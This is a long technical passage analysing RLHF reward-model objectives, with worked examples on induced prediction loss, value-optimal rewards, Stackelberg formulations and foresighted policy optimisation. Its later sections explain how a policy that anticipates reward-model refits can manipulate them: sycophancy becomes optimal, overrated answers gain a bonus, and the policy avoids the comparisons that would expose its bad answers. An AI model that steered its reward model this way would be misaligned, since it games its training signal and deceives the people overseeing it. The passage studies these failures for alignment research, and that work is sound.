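Consider one prompt with two possible responses. People approve of response A 70 per cent of the time and of response B 5 per cent of the time. The reward model predicts approval rates q_A and q_B, and the policy gives A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(q_A − q_B) / 0.005))

The loss on each judgement is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the actual verdict, measured in nats.

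| Reward model | q_A | q_B | Share of answers that are A | Approval of the policy's answers | Induced prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 0.05 | nearly 100% | 70% | 0.611 |
| Steering | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03% | 5% | 0.200 |

The honest model predicts both approval rates correctly, and its policy nearly always gives A. Its loss is still 0.611, because a verdict that goes one way 70 per cent of the time is hard to predict. The steering model correctly predicts approval of B but puts approval of A at 1 per cent, so its policy gives B. People reject B so consistently that the loss falls to about 0.200. No reward model could do much better, since the randomness in people's verdicts on B contributes 0.199. A developer who minimised the induced prediction loss would therefore choose the steering model and get a policy whose answers people nearly always reject.

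The honest model is stable, but the steering model is unstable because its policy still gives A about once in 3,000 answers. With unlimited data, a refit would correct q_A to 0.70 and the policy would switch back to A. With 1,000 judged answers, A would have about a 70 per cent chance of never appearing, in which case a developer checking for stability would find nothing wrong.

The gradient term that ordinary retraining omits has the wrong sign here. Suppose the developer starts with a reward model that predicts 37.5 per cent approval for both responses, so the policy gives each half the time. The ordinary term has a slope of −0.69 in q_A, so gradient descent on it alone raises q_A towards the true approval rate. The omitted term has a slope of +16.6, because verdicts on A fit the current prediction worse than verdicts on B do. The sum is positive, so descent on both terms lowers q_A and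 moves the policy towards B.

PARL and SAIL use comparisons rather than approvals, so the distortion takes a different form. If a policy always gives the same good answer, every comparison is between two equally good responses, and either is equally likely to win. Suppose A's true score is five points above B's, τ is 1, and the reference policy gives each half the time. Under a reward model that matches the true scores, the policy gives B only 0.7 per cent of the time, and the induced loss is 0.684, hardly better than guessing. A reward model that puts A only 1.25 points ahead has a loss of 0.543, because its policy gives B 22 per cent of the time and so produces more pairs with an obvious winner. The diversity that Ding and colleagues welcome can therefore include bad answers that make the good ones easy to identify.

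The problem is not limited to logarithmic loss. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied a forecaster whose published probabilities affect the outcome. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true beliefs gives the highest expected score whenever the report cannot influence events. A forecast is a fixed point if it matches the forecaster's beliefs once it is public. Under a strictly proper rule, the fixed points are exactly the stable forecasts.

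They proved that for every strictly proper rule, the only fixed point sometimes fails to earn the highest score, even when the forecast's influence is dampened. They also showed that when a smooth random process determines how outcomes respond to the forecast, the best forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability. At a fixed point, a small misstatement does not reduce accuracy to first order, but it generally has a first-order effect on how predictable the outcome is. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated responses, the average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.100.

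Changing the scoring rule is only a limited remedy. For two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules that keep the best forecast as close to the truth as desired. Under these rules, the penalty for an error varies enormously with the true probability. For three outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. There is also an important difference between their forecaster and a steering reward model, because the forecaster misstates the probability of an event that everyone then observes, whereas the reward model makes a false prediction about an answer that its policy hardly ever gives.

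In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) compared minimising the induced loss with naive retraining, which predicts the frequency last observed. The forecasts in their study influence a yes-or-no outcome, as with the biased coin. Suppose a drug would cure 70 per cent of patients, but a placebo effect moves the cure rate three-tenths of the way towards the rate its maker announces. Under their formula, the maker minimises squared error by announcing 85 per cent, and 74.5 per cent of patients recover. Under naive retraining, the maker announces 70 per cent, which matches the share of patients who recover.

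When outcomes move against predictions, as when drivers avoid a road that a forecast calls busy, minimising the induced loss can shift the outcome less than naive forecasting does. With the same starting frequency and strength of influence, a naive forecaster announces 70 per cent and the true frequency falls to 58 per cent, an error of 12 points. Minimising the induced loss gives a forecast of 58.8 per cent and a true frequency of 61.4 per cent, an error of 2.6 points. Further naive retraining would remove the naive forecaster's error, but Tsoy and colleagues found that in this case, in the long run, it still moves the outcome further from its original frequency than minimising the induced loss does. Their results assume a linear response, which a strongly optimised policy does not have.

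### Changing the outer objective

Defenders of the bilevel approach can reply that the choice of loss is at fault, and that it is still right to anticipate the policy's response. Chakraborty and colleagues' general formulation allows other losses. Its outer objective has one term for the quality of the policy's behaviour and another for any penalty or prior on the reward model's parameters. Predicting human verdicts is only the version of this objective that they apply to RLHF.

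A developer could use the penalty to keep the reward model close to one fitted on the reference policy's varied outputs. In the two-response example, if that earlier model had both approval rates right, adding to the loss twice the squared distance from its predictions would give the honest model the lowest total loss. But the penalty also preserves the earlier model's mistakes. If the earlier model had predicted 50 per cent approval for A, the penalised fit would settle at about 60 per cent, however many new judgements showed that the rate was 70. Oesterheld and colleagues make the related objection that regularised scoring rules no longer reward honest reports, even when a forecast has no influence.

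Another remedy is to subtract a bonus, say 1 nat, from the loss for each response that people approve. On fixed data the bonus is the same for every reward model, so a refit still recovers the true approval rates. After the policy adapts, the honest model's adjusted loss is 0.611 − 0.70 = −0.089, and the steering model's is 0.149. The honest model now has the lowest adjusted loss of any reward model, because the adjusted loss can't fall below −0.089 on A answers or 0.149 on B answers, and no mixture of the two does better than A alone. Any bonus above about 0.64 nats has this effect.

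The bonus works because it rewards approval, which prediction loss does not. In other problems that Chakraborty and colleagues describe, the outer objective directly scores how good the outcome is. For example, a designer places a robot arm's workbench to reduce the arm's energy use, and a government sets taxes to raise social welfare, anticipating how households will respond. The corresponding change in RLHF is to keep increasing the approval bonus. The ranking of reward models then depends almost entirely on how often people approve of the resulting policy's answers, and prediction loss only breaks ties.

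## The case for judging a reward model by the policy it produces

Supporters of value optimality would choose a reward model by the value of the policy it produces and leave prediction loss out of the objective. They see a reward model as a tool for training a policy, so they count its prediction errors as faults only if the errors make the policy worse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise says that RLHF aims at a good policy, which often doesn't require a perfectly accurate reward model.

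The reward model that produces the best policy may even have to be inaccurate. Researchers first studied this possibility in agents whose designers knew exactly what they wanted.

### Rewards for limited agents

A designer who uses reinforcement learning normally expresses a goal as a reward and trains an agent to maximise it. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) considered the origin of animals' rewards in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but hunger, fear and curiosity guide their daily behaviour. Many people still fear a snake after being told it is harmless, an example that Sorg's *The Optimal Reward Problem* (2011) borrows from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. The fear is useful to a creature that can't reliably tell which snakes are dangerous and may not survive a mistake.

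Sorg treats the choice of reward as an engineering problem. The designer has an objective U_O and picks the agent's reward R from a set 𝓡. The agent G, trained on R, acts in an environment M and leaves a history h of what happened. The best reward is

R* = argmax over R in 𝓡 of E[U_O(h)], where h comes from running G(R) in M

G(R) is the policy trained on a reward model R, and U_O is the true worth of that policy's responses. The value-optimal reward model, R*, is the one whose policy has the highest U_O.

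If 𝓡 contains the designer's own objective, the best reward in 𝓡 does at least as well as that objective, because the designer could always have picked it. The best reward can do strictly better when the agent is limited, for example by short training or poor memory.

Sorg demonstrates this on a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a worm at 0.04 and a fish at 1. To eat a fish, the agent must first carry a worm to it without eating the worm. The agent learns by trial and error and acts at random a tenth of the time. Sorg searched over the rewards for eating a worm, eating a fish and eating nothing, and recorded the agent's total score under the designer's values in lifetimes of 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

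For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favoured worms and heavily penalised fish, although the designer valued a fish 25 times as highly as a worm. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but it would have had too few steps left to benefit from it. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward favoured fish and penalised worms, which kept the agent from eating its bait. With the designer's own values as its reward, the agent switched to fishing only when its lifetime reached about 40,000 steps.

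The best reward can also favour behaviour that the designer does not value. In an experiment from *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, an agent lived for 20,000 steps among boxes that held food only in the second half of its life. The best of the 54,000 rewards they tried made opening a box more attractive than going hungry elsewhere, even while the boxes were empty. As a result, the agent already knew how to reach and open the boxes when the food arrived.

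A language model in RLHF is also a limited agent, because the KL penalty and the length of the training run both constrain it. This is why the user who preferred neutral political answers did better with an exaggerated reward. But Sorg assumes that designers understand their own preferences, and his computer could score every history exactly. RLHF developers use reward models because they can't score every history exactly.

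### A stable reward model with a poor policy

The conflict between accuracy and policy value shows up in an example small enough to solve by hand. Let a response be a single number a, say the amount of detail in an answer, with true worth

U(a) = a − a²/2

More detail helps until a = 1, where the answer is worth 0.5. Beyond that, adding detail lowers the answer's worth, and at a = 2 it is worth no more than an answer with no detail. The reward model scores the answer φa, so for any positive φ the score keeps rising with detail. The model is misspecified because no value of φ makes its score match U everywhere.

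The policy maximises φa − a²/(2η), where a larger η means harder optimisation. The second term penalises distance from the reference response, which is 0. It acts as the KL penalty, because the KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. The slope of the expression is φ − a/η, which is zero at a = ηφ, so the policy chooses that response.

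People then rate the response at its true worth, and the developer refits the reward model by choosing the φ′ for which φ′a = U(a). Dividing by a gives

φ′ = 1 − a/2

A stable model must satisfy φ = 1 − ηφ/2, so

φ_S = 2/(2 + η), a = 2η/(2 + η), V(φ_S) = 4η/(2 + η)²

This leaves out φ = 0, where the policy gives the response 0 and every φ′ predicts its worth correctly.

| η | Stable φ | Response a | Predicted and true worth of a | Value-optimal φ |
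|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.167 |
| 18 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.18 | 0.056 |
| 98 | 0.02 | 1.96 | 0.039 | 0.010 |

When η = 18, the stable model has φ = 0.1, and its policy gives the response 1.8. The reward model predicts a worth of 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, and the true worth is 1.8 − 1.62 = 0.18. Its prediction error is zero, so it is prediction-optimal as well as stable. A developer who pursued either target would be satisfied with it, even though a response of 1 would have been worth 0.5.

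To get that response, the developer needs φ = 1/18, or about 0.056. This value-optimal model predicts a worth of 0.056 for a response that is worth 0.5. Refitting the model to remove this error would raise φ to 0.5, and the next policy would then give a response of 9, which is worth −31.5.

The stable model does badly because the refit and the policy use different features of it. The refit matches the reward model's level to the true worth at the current response. The policy moves in the direction given by the reward model's slope. At a = 1.8 the level is exactly right, but the reward model's slope is 0.1 and the true slope is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. A little more detail would therefore make the response considerably worse, but the reward model scores it as a small improvement. If the developer lowered φ from 0.1 to 0.09, the response would fall to 1.62 and its true worth would rise to 0.31, but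 the reward model would predict 0.15, about half the true worth.

At η = 2 the stable and value-optimal models are the same. The reward model's slope is still wrong there, at 0.5 instead of zero, but the penalty happens to cancel the error. The stable model's policy stops short of the best response when optimisation is weaker and overshoots it when optimisation is stronger. As η grows without limit, the response approaches 2 and its worth approaches zero, the same as the reference response. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result, that the reward achieved by policies under a KL penalty falls further below the ideal as the reward model's error grows and as the penalty shrinks.

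A reward model with an extra term in a² would fit U perfectly and remove the conflict. Having people compare pairs of responses instead of rating them singly would nearly remove it too, if the policy's responses varied slightly around a. The difference in worth between two responses depends on the slope of U between them, so a refit would give φ′ = 1 − a. The stable model at η = 18 would then be φ = 1/19, with a response of 0.95 worth 0.499. Comparisons are the usual data in RLHF, so the example overstates the danger for a reward model whose only fault is the missing a² term. But comparisons don't always prevent the problem. The reward model that registered only length was fitted to comparisons, and its policy still ended up worse than the one the developer started with.

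Using the true worth U as the reward would also produce the response 0.95, because the penalty keeps the policy slightly below 1. The value-optimal φ offsets the penalty and achieves the full value of 0.5. As in Sorg's grid, the best reward for a limited agent does better than the designer's own objective, though here only by 0.001.

### Small average errors and large losses

The stable model in the example has no error on its own policy's output. Developers more often measure a reward model's error on the reference policy's outputs, before any optimisation. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a small error on those outputs does not guarantee a good policy either.

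They fix one prompt and let ε² be the reward model's average squared error over the reference policy's responses. They compare a developer's policy with some better policy π*, and call the difference in average true reward the regret. Coverage enters through the quantity

C = E[π*(y) / π_ref(y)], averaged over the responses y that π* gives

which is large when the better policy relies on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. (Here ε is an error, not the sensitivity of the data.) Their theorem holds for any training or selection method that uses only the reference policy and the reward model. For any bound C of at least 16 that the possible policies allow, there is a case in which the error is no more than ε² and the regret is at least

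¼ · √(C · ε²)

A reward model can have a low average error and still fail to identify the best policy. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two rare responses once in 10,000 answers. One of them is worth 1, and every other response, including the second rare one, is worth 0. The reward model scores both rare responses at 0.5 and all others correctly, so its average squared error under the reference policy is only 0.00005. But its scores are the same whichever rare response is the good one, so any method that chooses a policy from these scores falls short of the best policy by at least 0.5 in one of the two possible cases.

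The theorem concerns the worst case, and a typical reward model may do better. But Huang and colleagues observed the effect in experiments with best-of-N sampling, in which the reference policy generates N responses and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, even though the chosen answers' scores kept rising. An overrated response that appears once in 10,000 answers will almost never be among ten samples, but it has a 63 per cent chance of being among 10,000.

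### Accurate reward models that train slowly

In those cases the reward model makes errors that matter. But Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can be a poor choice for training.

Razin and colleagues study policy gradient, the standard way of training a policy on a reward. It takes many small steps that raise the probability of responses scoring above the policy's current average. If all the responses the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, none scores far above the average and each step is tiny. Accuracy measures only whether the better response in a pair gets the higher score, not by how much. Razin and colleagues measure the size of the differences by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own responses.

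Their first theorem sets a minimum on the time that training takes to raise the average reward by a given amount. The minimum grows in proportion to

(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3)

so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it tenfold. The theorem covers any reward by which one might measure progress, including the true one.

A second theorem compares two reward models for the same prompt. One ranks all responses correctly but scores the likely ones almost equally, and training on it can take arbitrarily long. The other gives a high score to one good response and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. Its accuracy can be as low as 2/|𝒴|, where |𝒴| is the number of possible responses, but training on it takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the initial probability of that good response. The proof treats the policy as a table with a separate entry for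 each response and assumes exact gradients, which real training only estimates.

Razin and colleagues then trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on several reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward in place of human judgement. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that none had an advantage just because its numbers were bigger.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
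|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all prompts paired with the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half the prompts | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, none | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Correct ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| The true reward itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the reward with perfect rankings and compressed scores raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate models. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

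The negative correlation is partly due to the design, since the researchers built one of these few reward models to be perfectly accurate but slow to train on. Their result is also about how fast the policy improves more than how good it eventually becomes. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward while changing less from the initial policy, and for best-of-N sampling a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. A developer with a fixed training budget should care about variance, but the experiments give no reason to think that errors in the reward model help in a long run.

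The table also gives some evidence for refitting. Reward models trained on the policy's own outputs had higher variance and were more accurate on those outputs. Models that did well on the dataset but poorly on the policy's outputs trained the policy badly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort reward model errors by their effect on training. The helpful errors give too low a score to a mediocre response that the policy already favours over the best one. An accurate score would make the mediocre response even more probable, and training can stall there for an arbitrarily long time. Other errors, such as a wrong score for a response the initial policy hardly ever gives, have almost no effect.

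That last finding seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who attribute the whole problem to errors on rare responses, but the two results apply to different amounts of optimisation. Shang and colleagues prove that errors are harmless up to a given training time if they are rare enough, and how rare they must be increases exponentially with that time. A short run may never reach the overrated response, while a long run, or a search through thousands of samples, can settle on it.

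Shang and colleagues also built versions of ranking accuracy that give more weight to the harmful errors. These usually predicted the trained policy's performance better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak. Reward model benchmarks can also predict policy performance poorly. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality under PPO, a common policy-gradient method. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that its own scores had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the results of PPO training, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other benchmarks.

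### A reward model for one particular policy

If a reward model is an instrument, its quality depends on how the developer uses it. An accurate reward model can remain useful after a change in training that makes a value-optimal one useless. The value-optimal φ of 1/18 is right only for η = 18. If the developer doubled η to 36 and kept the reward model, the policy would give the response 2, which is worth nothing. With the true worth as the reward, the policy would still give a response worth almost 0.5 at η = 36.

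A reward model's usefulness also depends on the initial policy. Razin and colleagues prove that some initial policies can improve quickly under one reward model and arbitrarily slowly under another, while other, equally good initial policies do the reverse. When they trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model varied with the initial policy. *RewardBench 2* reports a large drop in performance when the reward model and the policy started from different base models. Even the reward models with the highest benchmark scores then often failed to improve the policy.

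Whether a reward model is value-optimal therefore depends on the initial policy and the training method. A developer who changes either has to reassess which reward model is best. The value-optimal model can also score a good response far too low, so the developer needs another way to evaluate the policy.

### Measuring policy value

Critics of this standard can point out that nobody can compute V(φ). A developer who could measure true worth easily and reliably could train the policy on that measure and would not need a reward model.

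Testing the policy with human judges doesn't fully answer the objection. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that such a test usually relies on human approval, which also supplied the reward model's training data. Judges who prefer confident answers to correct ones would therefore approve of a policy that had learned to sound confident. The result also depends on the training algorithm, which may produce a poor policy even from a good reward model.

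The best reply is that choosing between policies takes much less judgement than training one. Training uses a score for every response the policy tries, while choosing between two finished policies needs only an estimate of which is better on average. If one policy's answers win 60 per cent of head-to-head comparisons, about 100 comparisons will put the result two standard errors above an even split. If they win 52 per cent, it takes about 2,500. A single round of new data in the periodic version of Google DeepMind's experiment contained 25,600 comparisons.

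Because the developer needs so few judgements, it can collect better ones. Specialists can spend an hour checking an answer that a crowdworker would rate in a minute, and some tasks have results that anyone can verify later. The independence of the judgements matters more than their number, because extra judgements from the same crowdworkers would reduce noise without correcting their systematic mistakes. Meta's live test, for example, exposed a problem with the twelfth chat model that the reward model had missed.

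The judgements are only part of the cost, because developers must also train a policy for each candidate reward model. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) say that the gold standard is to complete a full training run and test the resulting model, but that this is prohibitively expensive. They developed cheaper tests of the reward model alone, with 12 measures across 12 subject areas. They then carried out full training runs and had people judge the resulting models, to find out which measures best predicted those judgements. A developer could use such tests to choose a few candidates for full training runs.

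The number of finalists also has to stay small for a statistical reason. Suppose a developer compares 20 equally good policies with a common rival of the same quality, using 100 judgements for each. On average, the luckiest of the 20 will win about 59 per cent of its comparisons. The developer would have to retest that policy on fresh judgements before believing the result.

For some tasks, even specialists with plenty of time may be unable to tell a good answer from a persuasive one. Appealing to better judges then fails, and the developer can measure whether people approve of an answer but not whether it is good. Even where good judges exist, they can only rank candidates that someone has already trained. In the quadratic example, exact evaluations at three values of φ would determine the whole curve V(φ) and its peak, but a few evaluations would not be enough for a reward model with billions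 of parameters.

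## The case for a policy that anticipates the next reward model

Finding the prediction-optimal or the value-optimal reward model requires predicting how the policy will respond to each candidate. A developer can also train the policy to anticipate changes in the reward model, by training it to earn high scores from the model that will exist after the next refit instead of from the current one. The argument for this is that if people will judge the policy's answers and the refit will correct the scores, a policy trained on the corrected scores gains nothing from answers that the current model overrates.

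### Who moves first

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a move first, choosing it based on how the follower will reply. In RLHF, the players are training procedures, and a procedure is the leader if it accounts for how the other's training will turn out.

When the reward model is the leader, the designer chooses φ, and the policy trained on φ is the reply. PARL uses this order, as do Shen and colleagues, whose leader designs a reward so that the best policy for it behaves as the leader wants. When the policy is the leader, training chooses the policy's parameters, θ, and the reply is the reward model refitted to that policy's outputs. Gauthier and colleagues credit this second order to *STA-RLHF*, a 2024 workshop paper by Makar-Limanov, Prakash and colleagues. According to Gauthier and colleagues, *STA-RLHF* solved the game with nested gradient steps but did not work out analytically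 how the policy shifts the reward model. Gauthier and colleagues' own paper, from May 2026, also makes the policy the leader and includes that analysis.

The meaning of "optimal" depends on whether the reward model or the policy leads. If the reward model leads, the optimal reward model is the one that does best on a standard the designer chooses, which may be induced prediction loss or policy value. If the policy leads, the optimal policy is the one that earns the highest average score, minus the KL penalty, from the reward model fitted to its own outputs. That objective doesn't include the outputs' true value, so the developer has to hope the refitted scores track it. In ordinary RLHF, neither leads, and each trains against the latest version of the other. If the process settles, each is a best response to the other, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium and its reward model is stable.

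In practice, the choice of leader may depend on which side updates faster. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) tried both orders on simulated robots that learned from an expert's movements. With the policy as leader, they fitted the reward almost to convergence on the current policy's behaviour, then took a few policy steps. With the reward as leader, they changed the reward cautiously, using behaviour from all earlier policies. Both versions left out the term for the follower's response because it took a lot of computation. The policy-led version adapted faster when they changed the goal from hopping forwards to hopping backwards, and the reward-led version adapted faster when they made the robot heavier.

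Some papers use the same vocabulary for a different game. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, by Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), both players are policies. The first writes an answer and the second improves on it, so there is no reward model to refit.

### Foresight in the quadratic example

In the quadratic example, the reward model gives a response with a units of detail a score of φa, while the response's true worth is U(a) = a − a²/2. At η = 18, the stable model leads to a response with 1.8 units of detail.

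A foresighted policy treats φ as a consequence of a. Whichever response it settles on, people rate that response at its true worth and the refit makes φa equal to U(a). The score it can expect is therefore U(a), and after the penalty it maximises

U(a) − a²/(2η) = a − a²/2 − a²/36

The maximum is at a = 18/19, or about 0.947, where the answer is worth 0.499.

Ordinary training misses this because it treats φ as fixed. At a = 1.8 and φ = 0.1, adding detail changes the objective at a rate of φ − a/η = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so training stops. But the refit sets φ = 1 − a/2, so each extra unit of detail lowers φ by 0.5, and each unit of φ adds 1.8 points to the score. This second effect has a slope of 1.8 × (−0.5) = −0.9, so the foresighted policy uses less detail.

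| Who foresees the reply | What they optimise | Response at η = 18 | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Each side's current objective | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Reward model's designer | Induced prediction loss | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| Reward model's designer | Policy value | 1 | 0.5 |
| Policy's trainer | Score after the refit, less the penalty | 0.947 | 0.499 |

The policy's trainer does almost as well as a designer who knows the value of every policy, but only by keeping the chosen response. Refitting the reward model on that response gives φ = 10/19. Training a policy on this reward model in the ordinary way would then produce a response of 9.5, with a value of about −35. Anticipating the next reward model therefore produces a good policy, but not a reward model that anyone else could safely use.

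The result also requires accurate ratings. Suppose judges overvalue detail and rate a response at 2a − a²/2. The foresighted policy then chooses a = 1.89, close to the judges' favourite, for a true worth of only 0.10, because foresight protects only against mistakes that the refit will correct. This is still better than the stable outcome with the same judges, where a = 3.6 and the true worth is −2.88. Finally, the calculation assumes that the refit is exact on whatever the policy produces, which is a demanding condition.

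### The steering term

Gauthier and colleagues write the general problem as

maximise F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)), where φ*(θ) minimises L(θ, φ)

J is the policy's average score minus the KL penalty, and L is the reward model's prediction loss on the policy's outputs. This is a bilevel problem, like PARL's, but with the policy on the outer level. Changing θ affects F directly and also through the refit, so the gradient has two parts:

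∇F = ∇_θ J + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇_φ J

The first part is the standard policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second is what the paper calls the parameter-steering gradient. To calculate it, one needs to know how the best fit moves when the policy changes. At the best fit, the slope of the loss in φ is zero, and it must be zero again at the new best fit. This condition gives

dφ*/dθ = −H⁻¹ ∇²_φθ L

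where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to φ.

The formula becomes easier to interpret with influence functions, a tool from robust statistics. The influence of an example (x, y) is

I(x, y) = −H⁻¹ ∇_φ ℓ(x, y; φ*)

and it measures how the best-fit parameters would move if that example had slightly more weight in the data. The paper proves that dφ*/dθ is the average, over the policy's outputs, of each output's influence multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. The standard policy gradient has the same form, with the output's reward in place of its influence. The two parts therefore combine into an ordinary policy gradient on a new reward, the effective reward:

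r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨ḡ, I(x, y)⟩

The vector ḡ is the average of ∇_φ r over the policy's outputs, so changing φ in that direction would raise the policy's average score fastest. The inner product measures how much that average would rise after the refit if the policy gave this response a little more often.

The derivation assumes that the loss is strongly convex, so that refitting the reward model has a single best answer. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, point out that a Stackelberg equilibrium presupposes a selected best response by the follower. If many reward models fit the data equally well, the leader, here the policy, cannot tell which one it will face. Gauthier and colleagues tested the convexity assumption on a small network at 81 points during training, and it failed at every one.

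Ordinary training omits the steering term. According to the paper, this omission causes a failure it calls "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining on the resulting data reinforces the errors.

Proposition D.10 gives the clearest case. A response is a list of numbers y, the reward model scores it w·y, and its true worth follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at a target response. With a penalty of (τ/2)‖y‖², the policy's best response is y = w/τ, which points in the same direction as the weights w. People rate this one response, and a gradient step on the squared error moves w only along y. Retraining therefore changes the length of w but not its direction, so it cannot correct initial weights that point away from the target.

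The proposition adds that, if the peak is high enough and the steps small enough, a process that starts with small weights overshoots even the best response along that line. With the peak and penalty from the paper's linear simulation, if the initial weights point 22 degrees away from the target, the best response along the line is worth 6.0 out of a possible 10. Without weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, the process settles at a response worth 3.9. The reward model also predicts 3.9 there, so its error on its own policy's output is zero, as in the quadratic example. A policy that anticipated an exact refit could choose any direction, and would give a response worth more than 9.9.

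The proposition covers only ordinary training. The paper does not prove that a foresighted policy does better by the true standard. Whether such a policy does better depends on what the steering term rewards.

### Correction or manipulation

When people give ratings and the refit minimises squared error, the steering term is

(U − r) · ⟨ḡ, H⁻¹ ∇_φ r(x, y)⟩

If the inner product is positive, responses that the reward model overrates lose reward and those it underrates gain it. If it is negative, these effects reverse, and the policy gets extra reward for overrated responses.

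Gauthier and colleagues mostly describe the first case. They call the optimal policy naturally self-correcting because it discounts regions where the reward model overestimates true worth. But they also note that samples that push the reward model towards overestimating their own reward receive "a positive implicit bonus". They add that sycophancy is an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model in this way. Their general theorem rules out neither kind of behaviour.

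The quadratic example becomes a case of manipulation instead of correction if the policy can vary its answers. Suppose it gives a response of 2 nine times in ten, and a response of −4, far terser than the reference answer, once in ten. The first is worth 0 and the second −12. A single φ can't match both ratings, and the best fit is 0.923.

| Response | True worth | Score after the refit | Inner product | Steering term | Effective reward |
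|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (nine in ten) | 0 | 1.85 | 0.54 | −0.99 | 0.85 |
| −4 (one in ten) | −12 | −3.69 | −1.08 | 8.95 | 5.25 |

The reward model overrates the terse answer by 8.3 points, yet the steering term adds almost nine points to that answer's reward. Judges dislike terse answers so strongly that the refit raises φ, which also raises the score of every detailed answer. The policy's average score is 1.29, but its average worth is −1.2. After the penalty, its objective is 1.15, compared with 0.47 for the foresighted policy that always gives the response 0.947. The good result in the quadratic example therefore depended on the policy giving only one response, which allowed the refit to be exact.

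Adding a constant to the reward model, so that it scores a response φa + b, removes this opportunity. At the best fit, the slope of the squared error with respect to b is zero, which means that the errors average zero over the policy's outputs. The average score then equals the average true worth for every possible policy, and the objective becomes

F(θ) = E[U(x, y)] − τ · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

A policy that anticipates the next reward model can have the same objective as a policy trained on true worth. If the reward model includes a constant term, the inner product in the steering term is 1 for every response, so the effective reward is r + (U − r) = U, even if the reward model ranks individual responses badly. A neural network with a bias in its output layer has such a term. So there is a real case for anticipating the next reward model when people give truthful ratings, the refit has plenty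 of data and no weight decay, and the policy's trainer can calculate the steering term exactly.

However, comparisons do not determine the constant. The example in which long answers suited explanations but not facts, and the reward model scored only length, shows what can go wrong. Suppose now that the policy can tell the prompts apart and writes both answers in each comparison. A short answer gets zero in both kinds of score.

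| Policy | Long answers to explanation prompts | Long answers to fact prompts | Refitted lead of long answers | Average reward-model score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, at the stable model | 98% | 98% | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.49 |
| Long explanations, short facts | 95% | 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Nearly always long | 95% | 99.9% | 0.97 | 0.94 | −0.54 |

The refit learns about length only from pairs with one long and one short answer. The policies in the last two rows are so consistent in answer length on fact prompts that such pairs almost never occur there, so the refit learns about length almost entirely from explanations. Of the two, the nearly-always-long policy scores higher because it also collects the lead on fact prompts. The KL penalty, at τ = 0.05, subtracts at most 0.035 and does not change the ranking. A trainer with perfect foresight would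 therefore prefer a policy that is worse than the ordinary one and rarely produces the comparisons that would show this.

In Gauthier and colleagues' own model of comparisons, the policy can't use this trick, because the second answer always comes from a fixed reference policy. In the length example, half of all pairs contain one long and one short answer whatever the policy does, so the refitted lead stays at 0.20. Anticipating the next reward model then neither harms nor helps, because the policy can't change the result of the refit.

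### Foresighted policy optimisation

The remedy that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), adds the steering term to the ordinary objective, multiplied by a chosen weight. To avoid inverting H, they simplify the term in three ways. They treat H as the identity matrix, replace ḡ with the gradient of the response's own score, and use the current reward model in place of the refitted one. For squared error this leaves

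(U − r) · ‖∇_φ r(x, y)‖²

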